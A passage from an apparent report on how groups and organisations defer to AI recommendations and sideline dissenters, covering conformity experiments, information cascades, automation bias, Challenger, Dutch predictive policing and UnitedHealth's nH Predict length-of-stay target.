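People also go along with groups that have none of the features Janis described. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant sat with several strangers and said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The strangers worked for Asch, and in certain rounds all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them in about a third of those rounds, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the participants never gave in.

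When Asch had one of the strangers give the right answer, participants conformed only about a quarter as often. Conformity also fell when the lone dissenter gave a different wrong answer, so part of the benefit came from breaking the unanimity. This is an argument for hearing dissenters even when they are mistaken, since one person's weak objection can make it easier for somebody else to voice a good one.

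An office that records only objections makes it hard for doubters to find each other. Two analysts may each doubt the rating and wait to see whether anyone else objects. When neither does, each concludes that she is alone. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and Aldag traces the idea to work Richard Schanck published in 1932, four decades before Janis's first book on groupthink.

Asch's participants could see the right answer, but the shipping analyst has only an ambiguous message. If nine colleagues who reached their views separately disagree with her about it, it may be sensible for her to change her mind. Asch's results apply best to an analyst who is still convinced that the rating is wrong but says nothing.

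AI advisers may also be more persuasive when they agree with each other. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made a judgement, saw predictions from a panel of AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. In all three tasks, people relied more on a three-member panel when its members agreed. Disagreement could weaken reliance on the majority, but it did not necessarily make people's answers more accurate. A second model that disagreed with the first might therefore make an analyst feel freer to object without helping her judge when she should. The experiment did not test whether disagreement between models makes people more willing to contradict their colleagues.

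### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also fail because its members never combine what they know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member received all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, and a weaker candidate looked better to most of them. These groups still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate.

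Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They talked far more about facts that everybody knew than about facts that only one person knew. Groups that discussed more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

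Probability explains part of this. If each analyst has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to four analysts has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. The group can therefore spend most of its time on what its members already know, even if no one is holding back out of timidity or loyalty.

At the shipping office, one analyst might know about the boatshed, another that somebody has stolen a harbour tug's radio, and a third that two night guards have stopped coming to work. Each fact is easy to dismiss on its own. Everybody knows the model's rating, so it is the item most likely to come up. In several of the experiments on directive leaders, each member likewise had some facts that the others lacked. Groups with a directive leader mentioned fewer facts.

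A model could also solve the problem if it had processed all three reports. Its rating would then draw on facts that no single analyst had, and the group might do well to follow it. But a rating of "low" looks the same whether the model received all three reports or none of them. The analysts can tell which is true only by comparing what they know with what the model received.

### How ten analysts can reasonably back a wrong answer

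An information cascade can hide evidence even when everyone is honest, rational and unafraid. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described the process in 1992. People decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. At some point it becomes sensible to follow those decisions and ignore one's own evidence, and later decisions then reveal nothing new.

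Suppose, as in the earlier example with 1,000 cases, that the model is right 90% of the time and each analyst would be right 80% of the time on her own evidence. The threat is either low or medium, the two are equally likely at the start, and all the errors are independent. The model rates the threat as low. For an analyst whose own evidence points to medium, the odds that the model is right are:

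(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 9 ÷ 4

That is a probability of 69%, so she should accept "low". Every further analyst with independent contrary evidence divides the odds by four.

| Analysts whose evidence contradicts the model | Probability that the model is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% |

When two analysts have evidence against the model's recommendation, there is a 64% chance that they are right, and when ten do, the model is almost certainly wrong.

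Now suppose the ten analysts review the port one after another. Each sees the model's rating and her colleagues' decisions, and enters only "accept" or "object". The first analyst has contrary evidence, calculates that the model is still more likely to be right, and accepts. The second also has contrary evidence, and would object if she knew that the first did too. But the first analyst would have accepted "low" whatever her evidence was, so the second learns nothing from her acceptance. The second analyst therefore faces the same odds of 9 to 4 and accepts, as do the other eight, and the report goes out with a wrong rating that all ten analysts endorsed.

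It would be unusual for all ten analysts to have evidence against the model, but when the model is wrong, eight of the ten do on average. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 100 errors, and a cascade corrects none of them. If the office could see all the evidence and overruled the model whenever six or more analysts had evidence against it, it would make about nine errors.

The model's early rating matters because it is more reliable than any single analyst's. Without it, the first analyst would have nothing to defer to, so she would report what her own evidence indicated. A cascade could still develop, but usually only after at least two analysts had given the same answer. When analysts see the model's rating first, the cascade begins with the first analyst.

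A short note from the first analyst could stop the group from conforming to the model's rating of "low." She might write, "Low is probably right, but my source points to medium." This records her dissent without asking for an override or making her rating less accurate. A second analyst whose evidence also points to medium then has good reason to object. A form that offers only "accept" and "object" has no place for the note.

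Cascades are less likely to suppress very strong evidence. An analyst whose evidence is right 95% of the time should object even if she is the first to review the port, because there is a 68% chance that she is right and the model is wrong. Cascades suppress weaker evidence, which counts for little until somebody combines it. The loss is also smaller if the analysts' evidence is not independent. If all ten have read the same message about the boatshed, their ten doubts are worth little more than one.

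Real people are also less willing to give up their own evidence than the analysts in this example. Anderson and Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997, with students who guessed in turn which of two urns a ball had come from. But Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) examined 13 such experiments and found that the average player abandoned her own information only if the odds against it were more than 2 to 1. The odds in the example are 2.25 to 1, so some real analysts would probably object and others would not. Those who objected would be less accurate as individuals, but they would give their colleagues evidence that a perfectly rational analyst would have withheld.

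### Groups that share an automated adviser

Early experiments found that adding a second person gave little protection against a machine's mistakes. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced the errors of following wrong instructions, but not the missed events. A year later, Mosier and colleagues found that the bias persisted in professional aircrews.

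Two people checking independently should have missed far fewer events than one. In Skitka's earlier experiment, students working alone with a monitor missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce. If two people each missed 41% independently, both would miss the same event only about 17% of the time. The crews did no better than individuals, which suggests that their members were not checking independently. Each may have relied on the other to look, or both may have relied on the monitor.

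Groups may rely on an AI more than individuals do. Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, had groups and individuals use AI advice to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Members who disagree may use the AI's answer to settle the argument. If so, the AI would have the most influence when members have different evidence. But groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned wrong AI advice, which is an advantage for a dissenter. The participants were members of the public, so a panel of judges might behave differently.

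*Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), a more recent study of classroom debate teams that used a language model, offers some hints about why this happens. Participants' feedback indicated that the tool's convenience sometimes led them to rely on it too much and think less for themselves. Some who were short of time chose to think on their own before consulting it. The paper connects this with earlier research in which people who were less confident in their judgement were more likely to accept wrong AI suggestions. These accounts cannot show how much the tool changed the teams' arguments, but they fit Baron's view that self-doubt makes people go along with a group.

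People may copy their colleagues' habits as well as their answers. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn from experience and observe one another, and whose options include accepting an AI's output without checking it. Across the simulation's range of settings, users checked less when they saw others rely on the AI, and harder tasks led them to rely on it too much. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they cannot show that analysts behave this way. But the mechanism is plausible at the shipping office. If nine colleagues have accepted a rating within a minute, the tenth may assume that at least one of them read the messages.

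If analysts have stopped examining their evidence, there is no hidden disagreement to uncover. This would be worse than the cascade in the worked example, where all ten analysts examined their evidence and somebody could still recover it by asking them.

### Whether "AI groupthink" is groupthink

Some writers on national security now warn of an AI version of groupthink, in which an institution puts misplaced faith in a machine's recommendations. The danger is real, but it usually does not fit Janis's theory of groupthink. Janis was writing about small, cohesive groups under severe stress, and Aldag emphasizes that Janis did not intend the theory for routine problems. Rating thirty ports before four o'clock may be tiring, but it is a routine problem.

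If each analyst would have made the same mistake working alone with the model, the group did not cause it, and "automation bias" is the better name. This seems to describe the two-person crews, who made the same errors as people working alone. If the analysts privately doubted the rating but dropped their doubts in the meeting, a group process is a better explanation, though it could still be ordinary conformity rather than groupthink.

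The term could fit a different setting, such as a president and a few close advisers who must decide within hours whether to go to war. That group might meet most of Janis's conditions with or without AI. A model's recommendation could then strengthen groupthink by making the leader's preferred option seem neutral. A language model could give the group new rationalisations on request, and an automated summary that left out contrary reports would have much the same effect as a mindguard, without anybody intending it. These are reasonable guesses based on Janis's theory, and they share its weaknesses.

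A different problem arises when many analysts rely on the same model. Suppose a minister receives reports from three agencies, and all of them rate the threat as low. If each rating came from a separate source that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the odds that "low" was correct would be 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If all three agencies passed on the rating of a single model that was also right 90% of the time, the odds would be only 9 to 1. A minister who mistook these ratings for independent ones would be nearly certain of something that has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The analysts in the three agencies may never have met, so neither cohesion nor social pressure can explain their agreement.

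Buying three different models would help only if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Since people in *More Isn't Always Better* relied more on AI advisers that agreed, three similar models could make the minister more confident without making the rating much more reliable. An analyst who objected would then appear to contradict three agencies and three models, when she might be disputing a single mistake.

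## How organisations sideline people who disagree

An analyst who appears to contradict three agencies and three models is easy to dismiss, even if she is right. Managers who then sideline her may say they are correcting poor judgement, and sometimes they will be. Outsiders rarely know a manager's motives, so they need another way to tell marginalisation from fair correction.

### Signs of marginalisation and a test for it

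Marginalisation has four signs that an outsider can look for, though each also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it might look like at the shipping office | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost access to decision-makers | The analyst no longer attends the meeting where the head of the desk settles the ratings | The office made the meeting smaller |
| Worse evaluations | Her annual review gets worse and mentions her objections | Her objections were careless |
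| Removal of a post or unit | The office closes the desk that dealt with human sources | The desk had too little to do |
| Expertise reclassified as noise | The software team discards her corrections as inconsistent data | Her corrections really were inconsistent |

An organisation can sideline an analyst without demoting her. Suppose the software team treats every difference between the analysts' ratings and the model's as noise, meaning error that carries no information, and removes those differences before using the ratings to update the model. If an analyst disagrees with the model because of something she knows about a particular harbour, her knowledge then has no effect on the update.

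A manager who says he is correcting an analyst's poor judgement has to know that the judgement was poor. The most useful test of his claim is therefore whether anyone checked how the disputed cases turned out.

In the earlier example, an analyst who objected 40 times in a year was right about 12 times. Luck alone would put that number anywhere from about 7 to 18 in most years. If her manager finds that she was right only twice, that is evidence against her, but 14 would not be. A manager who hasn't checked how often she was right knows only that she objected 40 times.

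Managers who move an analyst without checking whether her objections were good have not necessarily retaliated against her. They may have moved her to cover for a sick colleague. But they cannot reasonably cite poor judgement as the reason. The clearest case of marginalisation would be one where managers checked, found that her objections were good, and moved her because of them anyway.

Some disputes are never settled. If the port doubles its guard and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the extra guards may have deterred the attackers. A fair manager can still check the analyst's reasoning, for example by finding out whether the men really did rent the boatshed.

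### Challenger and the burden of proof

In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, although engineers had warned against it. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the booster rockets, the shuttle broke apart, and all seven people on board died.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in a 1996 book that the Challenger launch was a disastrous mistake by people who were following their organisation's norms. She rejected the usual explanation that NASA managers, under pressure from schedules and budgets, had knowingly overruled engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, she spent ten years on a historical ethnography, which reconstructs from documents how the people involved understood their own decisions. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her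 on how she came to doubt the usual explanation. The official investigators had mistaken NASA's waivers, which were a formal procedure, for reckless disregard of requirements.

Vaughan called the process behind the mistake the normalisation of deviance. After some flights, engineers found more O-ring erosion than the design had led them to expect. They analysed the damage, the next shuttle came back safely, and engineers and managers came to accept such erosion as normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers also added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and that NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. The engineers who opposed the launch were therefore arguing against a belief that engineers had helped to create.

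The safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttles had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last launch, but a spacecraft with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight would still have about a 38% chance of completing that many safely. NASA did look at how its earlier decisions had turned out, but a safe landing could not show how close the seals had come to failing. Checking the outcome of a dispute is useful only if the outcome bears on what people disagreed about, so the shipping office would make a similar mistake if it treated a quiet week at the port as proof that "low" had been right.

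Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from learning what others know, even if nobody is hiding anything. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of the book, describes knowledge scattered among separate parts of NASA and a culture in which people explained away or dismissed unwelcome test results. The shipping office divides its work in a similar way. The analysts know the sources, the software team knows what material the model received, and the head of the desk may see only a rating and an objection.

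Shortly before the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the low temperatures. According to Columbia Magazine, they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. In effect, they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although nobody had proved that it was safe. When there are too few data to prove either case, the side with the burden of proof loses.

A default assigns the burden of proof in the same way. If the shipping office allowed a "low" rating only after someone had shown the port was safe, the boatshed message would probably be enough to delay that rating. Under the four o'clock rule, the same message has to be strong enough to overturn it.

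### How employees learn to keep quiet

A warning can fail like this without anyone punishing the engineer or analyst who gave it. But people who expect to be punished or ignored may not give the next warning. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems.

Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, trace the problem to managers' fears and beliefs. Top managers may fear negative feedback, and they tend to see it as less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. They may also believe, without saying so, that employees are selfish, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Managers with these beliefs ask for little feedback, and they assume that employees who criticise a planned change feel threatened by it or don't understand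 it. A manager who bought an AI model could easily respond this way to an analyst who objects to one of its ratings.

For a less personal explanation of the same behaviour, UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* suggests looking at how much authority managers have and what their employers reward. A manager who cannot change a system, or whose bonus depends on this quarter's results, has little reason to ask what is wrong with it. If the head of the shipping desk has no power over the model, he may discourage objections because he can't do anything about them, in which case teaching him to welcome criticism would not help much.

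In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) asked 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes, whether they had ever kept quiet about a concern at work. Thirty-four had felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses even though they thought it was important. Nine had kept quiet about disagreeing with company policies or decisions or with a boss's position, which is the closest to the shipping analyst's situation. Twenty-six of the 34 suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and were uncomfortable raising it too.

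Twelve people feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and eleven feared damaging relationships they relied on. Ten thought speaking up would make no difference. Nine feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. Many gave more than one reason.

From these interviews, Milliken and colleagues built a speculative account of how a label could harm a career:

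1. An employee raises a problem and gets a reputation as a troublemaker.
2. Colleagues trust her less and interpret even her ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble.
3. They leave her out of important discussions and cooperate with her less.
4. Without information and help, she does her job less well.
5. Her weaker performance makes people exclude her further.

If this account is right, a manager who reviews the analyst's work a year after her colleagues began avoiding her may find that it really has got worse. He could then mark her down without realising that the exclusion had caused the decline. A fair check would therefore have to cover the cases she disputed before the exclusion began.

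The interviews are good evidence of what people fear but weaker evidence of what happens to those who speak up. The sample was small, and the researchers told potential volunteers that the study was about raising problems with superiors, which may have attracted people with grievances. Morrison and Milliken themselves think employees can exaggerate the danger. If someone dissents and then misses an expected promotion, colleagues may conclude that the dissent was the reason, and the story will spread whether or not it is true. Employees could therefore stop speaking up because of one coincidence, without their managers knowing why.

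### A sales department that pretended to comply

An organisation can also sideline a whole group's way of judging evidence. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) examines this in a sales organisation where data scientists introduced a predictive model. Pachidi's earlier doctoral thesis, *Crunching the numbers* (2016), follows the introduction of analytics in the corporate sales department of a telecommunications company.

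*Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2024) describes a clash between the department's account managers and the data scientists over what kind of information mattered and how it should inform decisions. The account managers knew their customers through personal contact and long relationships, while the data scientists relied on predictions from large datasets. The two groups could not combine their methods. If an account manager said he knew a customer well, the data scientists' approach had no obvious way to use that evidence.

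The account managers pretended to go along with the new system while avoiding real change, which Pachidi and colleagues call symbolic conformity. The technologists promoted the system's benefits, which the researchers call symbolic advocacy. The pretence made the system easier to promote because it appeared to have willing users, and the promotion encouraged more pretence. The organisation eventually adopted the model in full, and predictions replaced personal knowledge of customers as the basis for sales work.

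*Make way for the algorithms* describes this as a change in the "regime of knowing", meaning the shared understanding of what is worth knowing, how to find it out, and who has the authority to decide these things. Once that understanding has changed, an account manager's hunch about a customer counts as a failure to use the data rather than as a competing judgement.

Because the account managers kept their disagreement private, the company had no disputed cases to check. If they had named particular customers whom they thought the model had misjudged, the company could have looked at what those customers went on to buy. The model may also have been better than they were at predicting sales, in which case the company was right to prefer it. When an organisation changes whose knowledge it relies on, it marginalises people only if it does so without finding out which knowledge is better.

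*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021), an ethnography of the development of AI for hiring, found that developers went back and forth between excluding and including the knowledge of experts in the field. The study emphasises that machine learning and expertise depend on each other.

### Intelligence officers who replaced the model's predictions

Among the Dutch police, people who distrusted a model's predictions gained influence. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, a study by Waardenburg and colleagues, follows intelligence officers at a police station in a large Dutch city. From October 2016 to April 2019, one of the researchers observed the officers for 565 hours, joined in their work, and attended management meetings. The team also held 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, police managers and patrol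 officers.

The police had developed the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to predict burglaries, car thefts and other common crimes. The model divided the country into small squares and used 47 variables, such as average house prices and the time since the last burglary, to estimate the risk in each. Squares with a high enough risk appeared in colour on a map. Police managers found the system too complex and left it to the intelligence officers, who had until then been low-status back-office staff who searched databases for colleagues.

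At first, the officers copied all the predictions into lists. Managers found the lists too long to use and wanted to know the reasons behind the predictions. The officers asked the data scientists why a particular square had turned red, but received only a list of the variables, which did not show which ones had mattered in a given case.

The officers then searched the police records for explanations. Victims who came home to a burgled house could often say only that it had happened between, for example, eight in the morning and six in the evening. The officers worked out that CAS seemed to count such burglaries as happening at eight, which would explain why it predicted so many for the morning. When they proposed another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars were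 not allowed, a data scientist answered that the location really was a parking area.

These exchanges resemble cases where expertise is reclassified as noise. The officers had made specific, testable claims, and the data scientists defended the system instead of testing them. But the officers did not need the data scientists' agreement, because they controlled what the police managers saw. They cut the weekly document from an average of 28 time periods and 56 locations to five periods and two locations. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details such as weak locks or the names of possible suspects.

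Managers liked the shorter document. Burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although Waardenburg and colleagues point out that criminals may have moved on to other crimes. Managers began to set aside about 20 minutes at the start of their meetings for the officers' advice.

Eventually the officers largely stopped basing that advice on CAS. They relied instead on a spreadsheet tool that organised past crime reports and made no predictions, and they presented their recommendations on a single slide without naming a source. "We don't refer to CAS anymore," one officer said. The head of their department thought it best not to bother the managers with such choices. The managers usually followed the advice and never noticed that its source had changed.

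The officers avoided being sidelined, but nobody checked their judgement any better than the data scientists had checked their own. The head of the intelligence department said that human intelligence was by definition smarter than algorithmic systems. Statistical formulas have a long record of outperforming experts, which gives good reason to doubt this claim. The officers would, for example, remove burglary predictions if no burglaries had happened in the previous week. This may have removed some mistakes, but it may also have removed the predictions from which managers would have learned something new. Nobody compared the two methods, so nobody could know whether the officers' changes sent police resources to better places.

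### Why a low override rate proves little

An organisation may judge whether its model works by the override rate, the share of recommendations that people change. A low rate can mean that experienced staff examined the model's recommendations and found little to correct, but it can also mean that the organisation has sidelined the staff who would have corrected them.

In the earlier example with 1,000 cases and a 90% accurate model, the office gets 260 objections if every analyst objects whenever she disagrees. A review that is 95% accurate upholds 76 of the 80 correct objections and 9 of the 180 wrong ones, so the office overrides the model 85 times.

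Over the next few years, some objectors leave and others stop filing forms. Their replacements see colleagues accept almost every rating and do the same, although the model's accuracy has not changed.

| Situation | Objections | Overrides | Errors left in the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every analyst objects when she disagrees | 260 | 85 | 33 |
| Half of the analysts have left or stopped objecting | 130 | About 43 | About 67 |
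| Nine in ten have left or stopped objecting | 26 | About 9 | About 93 |
| A better model (98% accurate), and every analyst objects when she disagrees | 212 | 25 | 15 |

The override rate falls from 8.5% to under 1% as the analysts go quiet. A manager could conclude from this that the model has improved greatly, even though the number of errors has almost tripled. Morrison and Milliken warn that top managers may interpret silence as a sign of consensus and success. The manager may then see even less reason to listen to the remaining objectors, making them more likely to leave too.

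The remaining objectors also become more conspicuous as others stop objecting. If ten analysts object, each accounts for about a tenth of the overrides in the monthly list, but once nine of them stop, every override has the tenth analyst's name on it. She may be behaving as she did three years earlier, but she now looks like the only person in the office who has a problem with the model.

A better model reduces overrides too, as the last row of the table shows. But the number of objections hardly falls, because analysts who judge for themselves still make mistakes and so still disagree with it. A sharp fall in objections is therefore a warning sign, even if the number of overrides looks acceptable. It isn't conclusive, since analysts may have learned to recognise the cases in which the model is more reliable than they are. To find out, the office would have to check the accuracy of ratings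 to which nobody objected.

A low rate proves even less if managers have made it a target, as the health insurer with the 1% target reportedly did. The rate can also mislead in the other direction, as the Dutch case shows. Counting how often police managers followed what they took to be the algorithm's advice would have made CAS look highly trusted, even though the officers who wrote that advice had mostly stopped using CAS.

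### When workers resist instead

Sociologists have often found that professionals resist or ignore algorithms. In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), Angèle Christin compared web journalists with legal professionals in criminal courts. In both settings she found a gap between what the algorithms were supposed to do and what they did. Both groups limited the algorithms' influence by dragging their feet, gaming them or criticising them openly. Sarah Brayne and Christin found similar resistance in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), based on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Police and legal professionals feared that the technology would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Some responded by dragging their feet or obscuring the data the systems needed.

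This is a serious objection to any claim that a model's recommendations will suppress dissent wherever an organisation installs one. An organisation can buy a model, announce that it has transformed the work, and find that most staff carry on as before. But quiet resistance does not necessarily preserve disagreement in a form others can use. Brayne and Christin concluded that predictive tools moved discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it was harder to hold anyone to account. The account managers in the telecommunications company also resisted, which helped the model to take over.

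Comparing the sales department with the Dutch police suggests some conditions that affect which outcome occurs, but two case studies cannot establish them.

The most important factor is probably whether a person has to pass a recommendation on before it takes effect. The intelligence officers could delete a prediction before any manager saw it, but an analyst who works under a default can't stop a rating this way, because it is issued without going through her.

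It also matters who promotes the model to the people in charge. In the sales department, technologists promoted their system. The Dutch data scientists worked in another building, rarely spoke to police managers, and met the intelligence officers about twice a year, so nobody was there to defend CAS when the officers stopped relying on it.

Finally, people who disagree with a model are in a stronger position if they have their own evidence that decision-makers value. The intelligence officers could search the police databases and offer managers a suspect's name or a short piece of advice. The account managers' evidence was largely personal knowledge that was hard to show to anyone else. Legal professionals may also find it easier to ignore a score if the law leaves the decision to them.

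The shipping analyst's position is more like that of the account managers than that of the intelligence officers. The rating takes effect automatically, her manager may have chosen the model, and her best evidence is one message from a fairly new source. She could still resist quietly, such as by phoning someone she knows at the port. That might warn the port, but the office's records would show that she had accepted the rating.

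## Cases from a health insurer, an intelligence unit and a welfare agency

The shipping office is a hypothetical example, and most participants in the experiments on automation bias risked nothing by contradicting a machine. Staff at a US care-management company, an Israeli intelligence unit and an Australian welfare agency could have put their jobs at risk by doing so. The evidence about them ranges from anonymous interviews to sworn testimony.

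### How nH Predict estimated a patient's stay

The health insurer with the 1% target is UnitedHealth Group, the largest in the United States. In May 2020 it bought naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital, including in nursing homes. NaviHealth's clients are insurers that offer Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but most of the evidence concerns earlier years.

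Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, describe how naviHealth's staff used its model, nH Predict. A case manager entered a patient's diagnosis, living situation and abilities, such as how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon. The program compared the answers with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimated how many days the new patient would need in a nursing home. It estimated 17 days for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing.

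The database records when similar patients left, which is not always when they were well enough to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay also depends on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can afford. Once staff try to end each stay on the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

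UnitedHealth and its critics disagree about what happened after the model produced its estimate. The company gives its version in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing that relies on staff declarations. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, use the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for nursing-home care. On that date, a case manager can approve a longer stay or refer the case to a physician, but only a physician can refuse cover. The company maintains that the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It has about 1,500 case managers for continuing stays and about 122 physicians.

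Even in this version, the model affects patients, because it helps determine when someone reviews whether they still need care. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose cover about two weeks earlier than one reviewed on day 30.

One patient's records suggest that physicians sometimes relied on nH Predict, contrary to the claim that they do not. In June 2019, the model estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to records that Ross and Herman obtained, a naviHealth physician had cited the estimate two days earlier when asserting that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative". But this is one case from before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and the physician may have cited the estimate without being influenced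 by it.

### The 1% target

Ross and Herman found the target in a case manager's written goals for 2023 and in a presentation to a larger group of employees, so it does not depend on anonymous sources. Patients' combined stays had to remain within 1% of the days that nH Predict had projected. If the model projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101.

The target for 2022 had been 3%, so it seems to have become much stricter, although the two figures may not be comparable. The 2023 target counted short stays, in which a patient quickly returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, but the 2022 document did not mention them. Short stays reduce the total number of days, which makes any target easier to meet.

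A simple calculation with partly invented numbers shows why the target was a poor way to judge an individual. Suppose a case manager handles 50 patients in a month and the model allots each of them 17 days, or 850 days in all. Her 1% margin is 8.5 days for the whole group. If the model is right on average but individual stays typically differ from its estimates by 10 days in either direction, the group's total will typically differ from 850 by about 70 days. She will then miss the target in about 45% of months through luck alone.

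One patient with a complicated illness could also put her over her margin for the month. A group representing nursing homes told a Senate investigation about a patient whose stay nH Predict put at 13.2 days, but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days longer. Sixteen extra days is nearly twice the margin for all 50 patients.

Luck would hardly matter across 100,000 patients, so a company could sensibly use the same figure to monitor its overall performance. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that if a case manager missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons and not judge her on that number alone. But the presentation tracked its case managers' monthly results against the target, and the written goals were for one employee.

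### Case managers who wanted longer stays

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target exposed them to discipline, and possibly dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. This made it risky to override the target by asking for a longer stay. Letting a stay end too soon could also cause trouble, because patients who appealed usually gained several more days while the appeal went on. Managers then wanted to know what the case manager could have done to get the patient out on time.

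UnitedHealth rejected the claim that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. The company and its former staff may partly be describing the same practice. For example, a supervisor might ask a case manager to explain her figures as a routine check, and she might take it as a warning.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only one of the three case managers in STAT's November 2023 report who gave her name. She said naviHealth fired her that spring for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She also said the company had first put her on a performance plan, and that she had missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her workload. If accurate, her account shows that the length-of-stay target contributed to her dismissal, but not that she would have kept her job without it. Nobody has published a comparison of the cases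 in which she disagreed with the model and what happened to the patients, so it isn't possible to tell whether her dismissal was marginalisation or fair correction.

Internal messages from 2021, reviewed by STAT, give better evidence of how the company treated disagreement. Staff in at least two states complained that physicians were ending cover for patients whom staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics. When employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior clinical manager told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

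According to the company's court filing, case managers can approve longer stays themselves, yet the messages show many of them asking physicians for permission. They may have referred only the doubtful cases, or the rules may have changed since 2021. The target may also have discouraged them from using authority they formally had.

NaviHealth also used a training document to prepare case managers for disputes with nursing homes. If a nurse objected that a patient was unsafe to leave, they were to say that the projection was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A company spokesperson said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is reasonable, and a nurse could answer it if she knew of what Meehl called a "broken leg", a decisive fact missing from the model. But it also leaves her to prove the prediction wrong, when neither she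 nor the case manager can see how the model made it.

Money could explain much of this without any automation bias. Nursing homes had for decades profited from keeping patients too long, and an insurer gains when patients leave sooner. Patrick Conway, who ran the part of UnitedHealth that oversaw naviHealth, reported with colleagues in 2022 that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20% on each episode of care. A company with this motive could have imposed a flat limit of 17 days without a model. Several former employees thought that the model was useful and that managers had misused it. nH Predict added a separate limit for each patient, which looked like a clinical finding and was therefore harder to dispute than a budget.

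### The Lokken lawsuit

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The case is named after Gene Lokken, who was hospitalized with a broken leg and ankle in 2022. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used AI in place of medical professionals and knew that the model had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has found the figure to be true. Even if insurers lost 90% of appeals, that would not be the model's error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

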